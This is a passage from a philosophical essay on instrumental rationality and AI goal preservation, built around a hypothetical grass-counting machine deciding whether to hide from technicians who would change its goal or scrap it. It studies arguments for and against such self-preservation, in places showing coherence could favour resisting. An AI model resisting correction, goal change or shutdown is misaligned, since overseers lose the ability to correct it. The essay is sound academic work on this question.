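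Several readers suspected that the argument works only for short-sighted agents. They pointed out that a machine that cares about how many paperclips it makes in the next step has no reason to protect its goal, but a machine that cares about its lifetime total does. Southan replied that short-sightedness is irrelevant. The table partly supports him, because the counter foresees all ten days under both ways of scoring, and the first still produces a tie.

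### Wide and narrow scope

Ronya's defence also depends on how exactly we state the demand to take the means to one's ends. Write $I_t(E)$ for "the agent intends end $E$ at time $t$", and $B_t$ for the agent's belief at $t$ that it will achieve $E$ only if it intends means $M$ at $t$. Let $R$ stand for "rationality requires that". The two standard formulations are then:

$$\text{Narrow scope:}\quad \big(I_t(E) \land B_t\big) \rightarrow R\big[\,I_t(M)\,\big]$$

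$$\text{Wide scope:}\quad R\big[\,\big(I_t(E) \land B_t\big) \rightarrow I_t(M)\,\big]$$

The two formulations differ only in the position of $R$. On the narrow-scope formulation, an agent that has the end and the belief must intend the means. On the wide-scope formulation, the agent must only avoid having the end and the belief without intending the means.

Let $E$ be finishing the count of the grass on the lawn and $M$ be hiding from the technicians. A counter that intends to finish and believes it must hide to do so, but doesn't intend to hide, can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by intending to hide or by giving up the belief, but it complies just as fully if it gives up counting.

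The narrow-scope requirement doesn't apply either to a counter that has already given up counting, since the condition $I_t(E)$ is false. The formulations disagree about a counter that still has its goal and doesn't intend to hide. Defenders of the narrow scope hold that if this counter dropped its goal, it would escape the requirement rather than comply with it.

Many philosophers find that description more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* calls this the symmetry objection, which is that the wide-scope requirement treats all the ways of restoring coherence alike, though they don't seem equally rational. In the clearest example, the counter would satisfy the requirement by persuading itself, against all the evidence, that the technicians weren't coming. A defender can answer that the counter would still be irrational, but for ignoring its evidence.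 This defender concedes, however, that an agent can meet the wide-scope requirement in an irrational way, so anyone who wants to excuse the counter for dropping its goal has to show more than that it met the requirement.

Both formulations concern a single time $t$, as does the philosopher John Broome's version, which *An alternative norm of intention consistency* sets out. In it, a person must intend a means at $t$ if, at $t$, they intend the end and believe both that the end would not come about without the means and that the means would not come about without their intention. The requirement does not relate what Ronya intends on Monday to what she intends on Tuesday, so she can satisfy it on both days as long as she drops her goal outright.

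### Marian's blue wall

A critic of the paper simplified another of its cases to show where the argument goes wrong. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She doesn't press it. According to the timing argument, she makes no instrumental mistake on either day, because she paints while she has the goal and no longer has it when she stops.

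The critic replied that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, but she declines to do something she knows is necessary for it. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection.

They accept the general principle behind it. Marian would normally violate means-rationality if she threw away her brushes on the first day, knowing that she would need them on the second. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If she loses her brushes, she will fail at a goal she still has, but if she loses the goal, she will no longer have it when she fails to achieve it.

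The critic answers that someone is instrumentally irrational when they don't take the means they believe necessary to their goal, whether or not they achieve it. A painter who fails because a storm knocks down her wall isn't thereby irrational, and a painter who does nothing may succeed because a neighbour paints the wall for her.

This answer is persuasive, and the exception also seems to excuse too much. Suppose a woman wants her sister to inherit her house. She knows that she will die this week and that her sister will inherit it only if she signs a will, but she doesn't sign one. When the house goes to somebody else, she will be dead and have no goals, so she too will never fail at a goal she has at the time, yet she is irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler can point out that signing a will doesn't preserve a goal. But their reason for excusing Marian, that she won't have the goal when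 the failure comes, applies equally to the woman.

The same reason would apply to shutdown. If the owners scrap the counter tonight, it will have no goals tomorrow, so it will never fail at a goal it has at the time. Anyone who thinks this is a poor excuse for the counter to let itself be scrapped should think it is a poor excuse in Marian's case too.

Marian violates even the wide-scope requirement. At her last chance to press the button, she intends to paint the wall, believes that she will succeed only if she now intends to press, and doesn't intend to press. She could avoid the violation by giving up her goal then, as Ronya does. But she can't coherently keep the goal for the rest of the day while knowingly letting it lapse overnight. The counter is in the same position if it still intends to finish the lawn itself and knows that the technicians will change its goal tomorrow unless it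 prevents them.

Even so, coherence seldom requires anybody to protect a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires an agent to intend a necessary means only if she believes that the means won't come about unless she intends it, and that she has to intend it now. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth may believe that she can't do it without causing pain, but she need not intend the pain, because she will cause it anyway. Similarly, an ordinary painter without Marian's problem doesn't need to intend to keep her goal, since she will probably still have it in the morning. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to submit the final paperwork if she trusts that she will intend it when the time comes, and Marian can leave the button until the evening if she trusts herself to remember it.

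### Whether a goal can be so easy to drop

Another reader thought the argument depended on a strange idea of a goal. An employee who tells the boss that their goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, is closer to lying than to describing a goal. On this reader's account, an agent with a goal has some mechanism that leads it to choose whatever it expects to achieve that goal. Abandoning the goal would not achieve it, so the mechanism would prevent the agent from deciding to abandon it.

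Southan agreed this was the issue he most needed to develop, and he was already writing another paper about it. In the meantime, he defended a definition of "final goal" that covers every goal that isn't instrumental. Some final goals might be shallow, meaning the agent could drop them without loss, especially if it feels no pleasure or pain. Since nobody knows what a superintelligence will be like, he didn't want to assume it would care about things the way people do.

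Southan also doubted that deeper attachment to a goal changes what an agent ought to do. He described an altruist called Ally, an egoist called Egon, and an AI whose final goal is to destroy buildings. Ally and Egon may relate to their goals differently than the AI does to its own. But Southan would want an explanation of why they should therefore protect those goals, and he doubted that he would accept it.

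The reader's mechanism doesn't supply that explanation, because it concerns what an agent will do. A phobia can prevent someone from boarding a plane without making it irrational to fly. A better version of the objection appeals to the counter's preferences. Suppose that at the moment of choice the counter prefers a counted lawn, and knows that it will probably leave the lawn uncounted if it drops its goal. If it then drops the goal, it chooses the option it ranks lower. Decision theory treats that as a mistake, however the counter feels about it the next day. To avoid the mistake, the counter would have to lose its preference along with its intention, so that it never chooses against a preference it still has.

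It is hard to see why a purely instrumental agent would abandon its goal. The counter has only one final goal, so no other goal gives it a reason to stop counting, and by hypothesis it doesn't revise its ends in response to reasons. If it did lose interest in grass, this would be something that happened to it, like a memory fault. The permission to abandon a goal matters more for agents that have several goals or can ask whether a goal is worth having.

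Southan found it plausible that AI systems will keep their goals anyway, for instance because people will build them to judge future outcomes by the systems' current values. But that forecast relies on assumptions about how people will build AI. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would also cover machines very unlike today's, and Southan objected to deriving it from instrumental rationality alone.

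### Goals that the agent cannot drop

The wide-scope requirement leaves the counter free to give up counting only if it is able to. It would be unable to if its engineers had stored the goal in a part of its memory that only they can edit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he ought to satisfy the wide-scope requirement, he ought to give up the intention to stay in power, give up the belief, or intend to kill. If he can change neither the intention nor the belief, he can satisfy the requirement only by intending to kill. If it is also true that anyone who ought to do something ought to take the necessary means to it, then he ought to intend to kill his rival.

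By the same steps, a counter that can change neither its goal nor its belief that hiding is necessary ought to intend to hide. Southan has said that an agent's keeping its goal because it can't change it has nothing to do with instrumental convergence. That is a fair reply if the only question is whether the agent will abandon the goal on its own. But the owners can still change the goal, so the counter has to decide whether to resist them.

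Defenders of the wide-scope view can question the principle about necessary means. In a well-known counterexample, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission, but he is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts. Perhaps, then, he ought not to accept. This counterexample is little help with the counter, because intending to hide is certain to make the counter coherent. Defenders have a more promising response, which is to deny that the ruler ought to be coherent. If he can be coherent only by intending a murder, he has a strong reason not to be coherent. This response is less effective when the necessary means is as mild as hiding in a shed.

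Another response, from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves. He holds that someone who can't revise an end is not governing themselves in that part of their life, so they have no reason to be coherent there, and coherence gives them no reason to take the means. Bratman acknowledges that the ruler would still be *irrational* if he didn't intend the means, and so has to accept that people sometimes have no reason to be rational. John Brunero adds that a person may not know that an end is unalterable. If they deliberate carefully and decide to take the means, they do seem to govern themselves, and so would again have the unwelcome reason to take the means.

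The timing argument therefore overlooks whether the agent can drop its goal. Rationality may not require an agent to protect a goal it can drop, but it may require an agent to protect one it can't, even though the goal is worthless, unless Bratman or someone else can show that there is no such requirement.

### Dropping an intention without thinking again

The timing argument assumes that an irrational agent must be irrational at some particular time. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's theory puts this in doubt. In The Brains Blog's *Rational Powers in Action III*, he treats baking a cake as an end that a person pursues over time, with breaks for other things. A baker can answer the phone between steps without any failure. If they take one call after another until it is too late to bake, they may have pursued the end badly even though no single call was the mistake. But throughout the afternoon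 the baker still intends to bake a cake, whereas by Tuesday Ronya no longer intends to eat cake. To criticise her, we need a norm about giving up an intention.

Several philosophers have proposed norms of this kind. Broome holds that rationality requires an intention to persist unless something cancels it, as reconsidering the matter can. Someone who simply forgets an intention violates this norm. Bratman holds that it is irrational to abandon an intention while remaining confident that one's grounds support it. Richard Holton argues that it can be rational to refuse to reconsider a resolution when tempted, even if reconsidering would change one's mind.

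These norms restore only a limited demand to persist. Ronya doesn't violate Broome's norm, because she deliberates on Monday night, but a counter that forgot about the lawn would. Bratman's norm is stricter. A counter violates it by dropping its goal on a whim while still confident that it has good grounds for counting. But it is unclear how the norm applies to an agent that counts grass for its own sake and has never taken itself to have grounds for doing so. Holton's argument would defend persistence by a counter that had resolved to finish the lawn because it expected to waver, but it wouldn't show that persistence is generally required.

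Southan, Ward and Semler could accept all of this, since none of these norms requires an agent to take the means to its ends. The norms also concern how an agent treats its own intentions. If technicians overwrite the counter's goal, the counter has not forgotten it or dropped it on a whim, so a norm of persistence does not require the counter to stop them.

### A goal the agent has reason to reconsider

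Suppose the counter comes to suspect that counting grass is a waste of time. Norms of persistence permit it to reconsider. If it then gives up the goal of counting, it violates neither those norms nor the requirement to take means to its ends, and it no longer has a reason to survive for the sake of the count.

As long as the agent keeps the goal, it can't coherently refuse a means it believes necessary on the grounds that the lawn may not be worth counting. But it can suspend the intention while it thinks. It would then merely want the lawn counted, which doesn't commit it to the means.

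A doctor who stops caring whether her patients recover has the same permission to drop her goal. She makes no instrumental mistake by dropping it outright, so any objection has to appeal to the value of curing people. If counting grass has no value, nobody can object in this way to someone who gives up counting it.

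## The view that a worthless goal gives no reason to protect it

The counter might have a reason to carry on even if it is free to stop, and so a reason to survive in order to carry on. Several philosophers' arguments imply that it has neither reason if counting grass is worthless. By a "reason" they mean a fact that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent thinks so. They can therefore accept that hiding from the technicians is coherent, given what the counter wants and believes, and still deny that anything counts in favour of hiding.

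### Creating reasons by deciding

The ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If intending an end gave a person a reason to take the means, the ruler would have acquired a reason for murder just by deciding to stay in power, even though that decision changed nothing about the rival, the country or the merits of his rule.

Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* cites a 1981 paper by Michael Bratman for the discussion of "bootstrap rationality". In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome (2005) finds it incredible that a person could gain a reason to pursue an end merely by adopting it. If adopting an end were enough, a machine with no reason to survive could give itself one by taking an interest in grass.

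Defenders of wide-scope requirements hoped to avoid this result, since the ruler can satisfy such a requirement by giving up his ambition. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, argued that they had not avoided it. Suppose that the counter has a reason to be coherent, and leave aside the possibility that it changes its beliefs. Then:

1. The counter has a reason to bring it about that it either drops its goal or hides.
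2. Hiding would bring this about.
3. So the counter has a reason to hide.

The same inference would fail for "ought". Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, gives the example of someone who ought to buy a gallon of milk from a shop that stocks two brands. It doesn't follow that they ought to buy brand A. But they plausibly have a reason to buy A and a reason to buy B, though no reason to buy both. Raz concluded that to avoid bootstrapping, one must reject the first step and deny that there is a reason to be coherent as such.

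Broome thought the inference was bad even when applied to reasons. Suppose you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. You could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but he thought you plainly have no reason at all to kill yourself. In a follow-up article, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), Raz answered that perhaps you do have such a reason, but one so slight that mentioning it would normally be misleading.

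Some decisions create reasons. Someone who promises to feed a neighbour's cat then has a reason to feed it. Raz accepts this, but he thinks general considerations about promising explain why promises bind and limit when they do. A decision can also create reasons by leading someone to change their circumstances. Once someone has bought golf clubs, for example, playing golf costs them less than taking up tennis would. Neither explanation gives the counter a reason to protect its worthless goal. It hasn't promised anyone a total, and its partial count, unlike half a dictionary, isn't a good start on something useful.

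The bootstrapping argument has a gap, however, because the counter never decided to count grass. Its engineers gave it that goal. People can't usually take up desires at will either, so a philosopher can agree that deciding creates no reasons and still hold that desires do. Schroeder holds a view of this kind, as does Sobel (2005) in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*. An answer to them has to explain why even an unchosen goal would give no reason.

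### Reasons for means come from reasons for ends

Raz's explanation starts from the point of view of the person acting. A sick woman has a reason to take her medicine because the illness threatens her health and interferes with her life. She wouldn't cite the fact that curing it is one of her goals. Whatever justifies the goal also justifies the means, and having the goal gives her no additional reason.

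Raz stated this as the facilitative principle. If we have a reason to do something and no competing reason defeats it, we have a reason to follow any one of the plans that would help us do it, but not more than one. The principle doesn't mention the agent's goals. Raz gives the example of Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. She has a reason to feed the child, so she has a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child isn't one of her goals.

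Annabel's case shows that an agent can have a reason to take a means without having the end. It doesn't show that having an end *never* gives a reason, since reasons could have more than one source. Raz defends this stronger claim by arguing that an intention is a fact like any other. The fact that a tree leans north gives him no reason to go north, and he doesn't see how his own intention to go north could give him one. The intention is more likely than the tree to make him go, but that doesn't give him a reason to go. This argument applies to goals that engineers install as well as to goals that people choose.

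He does allow goals a smaller role. Buying a rare stamp makes sense for a collector and for hardly anyone else, and today's run matters more to someone trying to run a marathon every day in August. But goals can make this difference only if they are worth pursuing.

For the counter, the reasons would have to pass along a chain:

$$\text{finish the count} \;\rightarrow\; \text{keep the goal} \;\rightarrow\; \text{keep existing} \;\rightarrow\; \text{hide}$$

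The counter may have a reason to do each of the other things because it helps with the one before, but only if there is a reason to finish the count. Otherwise, the counter has no such reason to do any of them, even if each is essential to the one before.

The counter may still have a reason to survive. Suppose its camera is the only thing that would detect a child falling into the garden pond. The facilitative principle then gives it a reason to keep running, even though, like Annabel, it doesn't care about children. But it could watch the pond just as well if its goal were changed to watering flowers, so the child's safety gives it no reason to protect its current goal. If the flowers are worth watering, it has a reason to accept the change.

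Rawls's man also differs from the counter in that he enjoys counting grass. Raz could say that this pleasure is worth having and gives the man a reason to count, and therefore to stay well enough to count. If the counter feels nothing, it has no such reason.

### A reason to eat your car

Raz relies partly on the intuition that people with worthless or evil goals have no reason to take the means to them. Schroeder replied that we should distrust intuitions of this sort. In his example, someone wants to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn and would need security clearance to do it. This person seems to have no reason to apply for clearance, but Schroeder argued that it would seem this way even if they had a reason, as long as it was weak enough.

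When somebody tells you there is a reason to do something, you assume they mean a reason worth thinking about. You assume this even more if they don't say what the reason is, because there is some trivial reason to do almost anything. Schroeder tested this idea by telling his readers they had a reason to eat their cars, which sounds false. It sounds a little less absurd when he adds that a car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron, and less absurd still when he admits that this reason is about as poor as reasons get.

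Schroeder also had a positive argument, based on how reasons for belief weaken. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave the library and pull a book from under his shirt. This is a reason to believe that he stole a book. It becomes a worse reason if you learn that Tom has an identical twin, but it is still a reason, because a third identical sibling would make it worse still. Now suppose instead that you notice a film crew and hear the director call for another take. What you saw no longer seems to be any reason to think that Tom stole a book. Schroeder suggests that it is still a reason, weakened in the same way, only much further. If a goal's worthlessness has a similar effect, then the grass counter has a reason to do what counting grass requires, but a very weak one.

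Raz answered that some facts do cancel reasons completely, as when somebody releases you from a promise. This is plausible, but he can't dismiss Schroeder's point about weak reasons, because he relied on it when he answered Broome's example about hunger. He can say that the two cases are different. Not being hungry has some value, so there is a reason for it, which passes to any way of avoiding hunger, however dreadful. If counting grass has no value, there is no reason to pass to the means of doing it.

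One way to test for a very weak reason to do something is to remove the reasons against doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve the pain. A second drug would cancel the first drug's effect, then combine with it to form a third drug that would also relieve the pain. If the doctor had even a slight reason to give the second drug, that reason would outweigh the drawbacks of giving it once they became small enough. It never seems to, which suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it.

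If the counter could hide without effort and without bothering anybody, Raz would say that it still has no reason to hide. A desire theorist would say that its desire to finish the count is a reason, and that this is enough when there is no reason against hiding. The case doesn't settle who is right, but it does show that the disagreement matters little in practice. The counter's owners have paid for a machine and want their flowers watered. If that matters at all, it outweighs a reason as weak as the reason to eat a car.

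### Willing an end

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, reached a conclusion close to Raz's by asking what it is to have an end. If a person's end is just whatever they are pursuing, they can never neglect it, because once they stop pursuing it, it is no longer their end. A principle against neglecting one's ends would then be impossible to violate, so it couldn't guide anyone. For neglect to be possible, having an end has to involve a commitment that the person may fail to live up to.

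According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Korsgaard holds that someone who wills an end gives themselves a kind of law, and that to do this they must regard the end as good in some sense and think there is a reason to pursue it. She concluded that reason can demand that we take means only if it also demands that we have certain ends. Raz derives reasons from what is valuable, whereas Korsgaard derives them from the agent's autonomy, but they agree that practical reason must include more than a rule about means.

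Her account has trouble with people who pursue things they see no good in. Such a person can still pursue them competently or incompetently, so some standard for choosing means seems to apply to them even though they haven't endorsed the end. She also argued that someone who always lets timidity, idleness or depression divert them never really wills anything, and so isn't an agent. That argument explains what is wrong with constant failure, but it doesn't cover someone who fails only once.

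Regarding an end as good is also different from being right about it. A counter convinced that counting matters could will the count in Korsgaard's sense, even if it was wrong. Her argument applies more directly to a counter that counts without any opinion about whether counting is worthwhile.

The philosopher Warren Quinn described an agent much like this in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that it is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, he isn't trying to avoid silence, and he sees nothing else good about having a radio on. Quinn could not see how this state gave him even a weak reason to turn on radios.

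The man didn't choose his disposition, so the example fills the gap in the bootstrapping argument. If a desire were only a disposition to bring something about, desires would give no reasons by themselves. The example also applies to self-preservation, since it is hard to believe that the man would gain a reason to stay alive by realising that many radios will stay off if he dies.

A desire theorist can reply that the man doesn't have a real desire. When people want things, they are usually attracted to them, expect to enjoy them, or keep thinking about what makes them appealing. Perhaps reasons come from desires of this fuller kind. That would protect the theory as an account of human reasons, but it would give the counter reasons of its own only if its goal is more than a mechanism that keeps it counting and steers it away from interruptions. Engineers can build such a mechanism into a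 system that doesn't find grass appealing.

### Aims that are irrational in themselves

A goal can lack support without being irrational, but Derek Parfit argued that some aims are irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he distinguished several versions of the present-aim theory, on which what a person has most reason to do depends on what they want now. On the simplest version, they have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires. On another, what they have most reason to do depends on what they would want if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. On the critical version, some desires are intrinsically irrational and give no reason for acting, and people may also be rationally required to have certain desires.

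If wanting to count grass were irrational in this sense, then under the critical theory the counter would have no reason to hide. It wants to survive only so that it can count, so discarding the desire to count would also remove its reason to survive.

Parfit's best-known example is the man who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, the case on which Bostrom took no position. The man knows that an operation would hurt as much on Tuesday as on Wednesday and that he will mind the pain when it comes, and he isn't confused about anything else. Parfit objected that the man treats two equally bad pains differently because of something that doesn't matter.

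Sharon Street disagreed in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she thinks the man seems irrational only because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. If his preferences change at midnight, he won't mind booking Tuesday's operation, but on Tuesday morning he will do all he can to get out of it. He is then more like two people fighting over a body than one person with a strange preference.

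Alternatively, his attitude may stay the same when Tuesday comes. Street imagines someone called Indy, whose odd evolutionary history makes him feel detached from pain on Tuesdays, much like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. If Indy doesn't suffer from pain on Tuesdays in the ordinary way, it is sensible for him to have his operations then.

Chappell replied that Indy doesn't care which day it is. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it must be Tuesday. His preference responds to how much he suffers. To test whether he is indifferent to Tuesdays as such, pain has to feel as bad to him on a Tuesday as on any other day. Chappell therefore offers him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, from a machine that also convinces him it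 is Wednesday so that he won't feel detached. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as Parfit's original man.

This shows that Indy is not a clean example of the preference Street set out to defend. It doesn't prove that the preference is irrational, because the last step still relies on an intuition. Someone who defends coherent but eccentric agents could say that choosing Tuesday is merely very strange, but they would have to say this about a person who chooses agony over moderate pain and will fully feel the agony.

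Street's approach could also be used to defend counting grass. Imagine a woman who finds it absorbing, notices tiny differences between the blades, and goes home calm. She doesn't seem foolish. But we can reply much as Chappell does. Absorption and calm are worth having, so the added details give her a reason to count, and the example doesn't help us understand someone who counts for the sake of the total alone.

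Even if Parfit was right that the Tuesday preference is irrational, it doesn't follow that the counter's goal is. The man with the Tuesday preference ignores a strong reason, the agony of the operation, whereas a counter working on an empty lawn may not be ignoring any reason. Parfit's example challenges Hume's claim that no preference is contrary to reason, but showing that the counter has no reason to count still requires an argument like Raz's or Quinn's.

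### Neglecting a worthless goal

An agent that has a worthless goal and neglects it still seems to make a mistake, which is puzzling if such a goal gives no reason to take the means. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a certain car. She knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but she says she has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is a good buy. Raz agrees that someone with evil or worthless ends can be irrational in the same way.

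He explains it as a malfunction. People have capacities for recognising and responding to reasons, including the ability to reach a decision and stick to it. These capacities can work badly even when the result is good. If the counter means to hide but dithers until the technicians arrive, the outcome may be better than if it had been decisive, but only by luck, and the dithering is still a defect.

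Schroeder objected that this explanation brings back the reasons Raz wanted to get rid of. If it is valuable for an agent's capacities to work properly, then presumably the agent has a reason to make them work properly each time. Hiding is one way for the counter to do that, so by Raz's own facilitative principle, it has a reason to hide.

Raz answered that a capacity can be valuable even if not every use of it is. It is good to be able to play chess, but we don't have a reason to play whenever we could do it well. He thought hearing was a closer comparison, because we don't choose to start reasoning. Hearing is valuable, but not every sound is worth hearing. Similarly, he saw no value in being rational about how to carry out a murder. People also don't ordinarily treat being rational as their reason for acting. If John's baby needs milk and the shop has it, that gives him a reason to go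 there. It would be odd for him to go in order to avoid being irrational.

This answers Schroeder's objection, though it makes the criticism of the counter quite mild. A counter that fails to hide has malfunctioned, but it had no reason to hide.

Sobel raised a harder case for anyone who thinks that rationality is just the attempt to respond to value as one sees it. You think it would be crazy to go to a party, but you decide to go anyway. You ought to bring beer if you go, but you forget. You have made a practical mistake, but you haven't failed to pursue anything you thought worth pursuing. Sobel compared this to the difference between a valid argument and a sound one. We can tell that forgetting the beer was a mistake without knowing whether the party was worth attending, just as we can tell that an argument is invalid without knowing whether its premises are true.

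Raz would probably answer by drawing on what he says about people who act against their better judgment. Someone who gorges on chocolate enjoys the taste, so they see *some* reason to do it, and hence some reason to take the means. Similarly, you may have decided to go to the party because it might be fun. This answer works for most human cases, since people rarely do things they see no point in at all. It wouldn't work for Quinn's man, who sees no point in turning on radios, if he forgot to bring a plug for one.

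Neglecting an end is not always a malfunction, though. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly has pointed out that people sometimes fail to pursue an end because they have realised, without being aware of it, that they shouldn't. A student who keeps missing the deadline for law school applications may have realised this about law school. Raz replied that the student is not irrational if they have in effect given up the end, but is still irrational if they are torn between keeping it and dropping it, however much we sympathise.

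### Coherent without a good reason

Many of these disagreements look like a mix-up between the two senses of "rational". Perhaps the counter is structurally rational when it hides, because its attitudes fit together, and yet has no good reason to hide. The people who call it rational and the people who call it irrational would then both be right. If we accept Raz's view of reasons, the cases come out like this:

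| Case | Coherent? | Good reason to take the means? |
|---|---|---|
| The counter hides so that it can finish the lawn | Yes | No |
| The counter means to finish and believes it must intend to hide, but doesn't intend to | No | No |
| A doctor gets vaccinated so that she can keep treating patients | Yes | Yes |
| The doctor means to keep treating patients and believes she must now intend to get vaccinated, but doesn't intend to | No | Yes |

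Separating the two questions clears up a good deal, because Hume's modern followers can then maintain that the counter who hides is coherent without denying Raz's claim that the counter has nothing worthwhile to gain.

But distinguishing two senses of the word doesn't settle whether desires give reasons. Sobel would put "Yes" in the last column for the hiding counter if the count is what it most deeply cares about, and Schroeder would say it has at least a weak reason. Both disagree with Raz about what reasons there are.

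Another disagreement concerns the middle column. We can agree that the hiding counter is coherent and still ask why it should care about being coherent. Niko Kolodny asked this about coherence in general in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). Kurt Sylvan observes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of broader doubts, which Kolodny and Broome explored, about whether there is any reason to be coherent. This matters because the three-step argument about dropping the goal or hiding assumes that there is such a reason. If there is, a worthless goal might give the counter some reason to survive.

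### Whether coherence matters in itself

Even if coherent agents do better over time, this supports only having a general tendency to be coherent, which can be useful even if it does no good on a particular occasion. Kolodny doubted that coherent agents do better at all. People can become coherent by changing their attitudes for the worse as easily as for the better, as the ruler does if he resolves his conflict by deciding on murder.

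Jonathan Way suggests that an agent has a reason to avoid incoherence because it wastes attention. An agent that intends an end but not the means keeps monitoring its progress and watching for opportunities it won't use. The counter would have this reason too, since it would be using its battery on a plan it wasn't going to carry out. But it could stop the waste just as well by dropping the plan. If counting is worthless and hiding has drawbacks, dropping the plan is the better way to save the battery.

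Bratman's appeal to self-government would apply even when incoherence has no bad effects, because he thinks governing oneself is worthwhile for its own sake. It is less clear that self-government is worthwhile for a machine whose only project came from its engineers. Even if it is, an agent can govern itself by giving up a goal.

Alex Worsnip thinks that facts about coherence are reasons to treat certain combinations of attitudes as off-limits when deciding what to do. On this view, the counter shouldn't consider intending to finish, believing that it must intend to hide, and not intending to hide. This would give coherence some authority, but the counter would still have to choose between hiding and giving up the count, and nothing in Worsnip's proposal favours hiding. Unless the counter is unable to give up the count, the choice would have to depend on the count's value.

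Other philosophers, including Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, try to explain what is wrong with incoherence without assuming a reason to be coherent. They argue that an incoherent agent always has some attitude that it ought not to have anyway, or lacks one that it ought to have. The counter fits this account if it ought not to intend something pointless. But the account has to cover every case, and sometimes an intention is neither required nor forbidden. If I need a can of beans and there are two equally good cans on the shelf, I may intend to take the left one, but I don't have to. If I intend to take it but refuse to reach for it, I am incoherent, though it is hard to find a single attitude that I ought to change. A defender could say that choosing the left can gives me an extra reason to take it, but this would restore some of the power to create reasons that the bootstrapping argument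 denied to intentions.

Kolodny's own explanation is that coherence only seems to have authority. When we tell people they are being irrational, we are pointing out what they already believe they have reason to do. If the counter believes that it has good reason to finish the lawn and that it must hide to do so, it will feel that it ought to hide. If counting is in fact worthless, that feeling is mistaken, and there is no separate requirement to be coherent. If the counter already believes that counting is worthless, its own beliefs favour stopping.

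The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this explanation. A woman intends to kill her boss, though she knows that she ought to give up the intention. She believes that she can succeed only by poisoning the office coffee, so she comes to intend that too. She has gone against her reasons and her own judgment, yet she seems to have satisfied a requirement that she was violating before. If so, coherence requires more than following one's own view of one's reasons. A counter that hides for the sake of a goal it believes to be worthless would then be satisfying the same requirement.

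## The view that the answer depends on the agent's own doubt

An agent may not know whether its goal is worthless. Suppose the counter suspects that a complete record of a lawn has no value, and that it is crushing insects whose lives matter with its wheels. But it also thinks the record may be worth making for its own sake, like a catalogue of the stars. On the fourth view, what the counter should do depends on how likely it thinks each possibility is and how much is at stake.

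### How confident the agent has to be

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, worked out a method for choosing between options when you don't know which moral view is right. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. As in an expected utility calculation, they multiply the option's choiceworthiness under each view by the person's confidence in that view, then add the results to get its expected choiceworthiness. On their method, the appropriate option is the one with the highest total.

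It can make sense to give probabilities to views about what matters, even though whether a record of a lawn has value isn't a matter of chance. The thousandth digit of pi isn't a matter of chance either, but MacAskill and colleagues point out that someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. They also imagine a woman who is sure that she mustn't eat persons but doesn't know whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be bizarre if she had to settle which it was before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

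Let $p$ be the counter's confidence that counting is worthwhile. Let $v$ be the value of counting if it is worthwhile and $h$ the harm it does if it isn't, and let stopping be worth 0. Then:

$$EC(\text{pursue}) = p\,v - (1-p)\,h$$

Pursuing the goal beats stopping when this total is above zero, which means that $pv > h - ph$. Adding $ph$ to both sides and dividing by $v+h$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{h}{v+h}$$

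If $v$ and $h$ are both 10, the counter has to be more than 50 per cent confident that its goal is worthwhile. If $h$ is only 1, about 9 per cent is enough, so it can be right to pursue a goal that is probably not worthwhile. If the madman's nuclear war would be worth 10 if his goal is worthwhile and do a million units of harm if it isn't, he would have to be more than 99.999 per cent confident.

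The method works only if $v$ and $h$ are on the same scale, though they come from different views about what matters. MacAskill and colleagues think that such comparisons are often possible, but they show how much can depend on how the comparison is made. Suppose someone thinks that killing a person is a thousand times as bad as letting one die, and then considers the view that the two are equally bad. That view could mean that letting a person die is as bad as they thought killing was, or that killing is only as bad as they thought letting a person die was. The counter has the same problem if it considers the view that insects matter as much as mice, which could mean that insects matter more than it thought or that mice matter less. If the first reading makes $h$ 1,000 and the second makes it 1, then with $v$ at 10 the threshold is either 99 per cent or 9 per cent.

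### Goals that are at worst pointless

If the counter's wheels don't hurt anything, then $h = 0$ and the threshold is zero. Any chance that counting is worthwhile justifies it, because the counter loses nothing if it is wrong.

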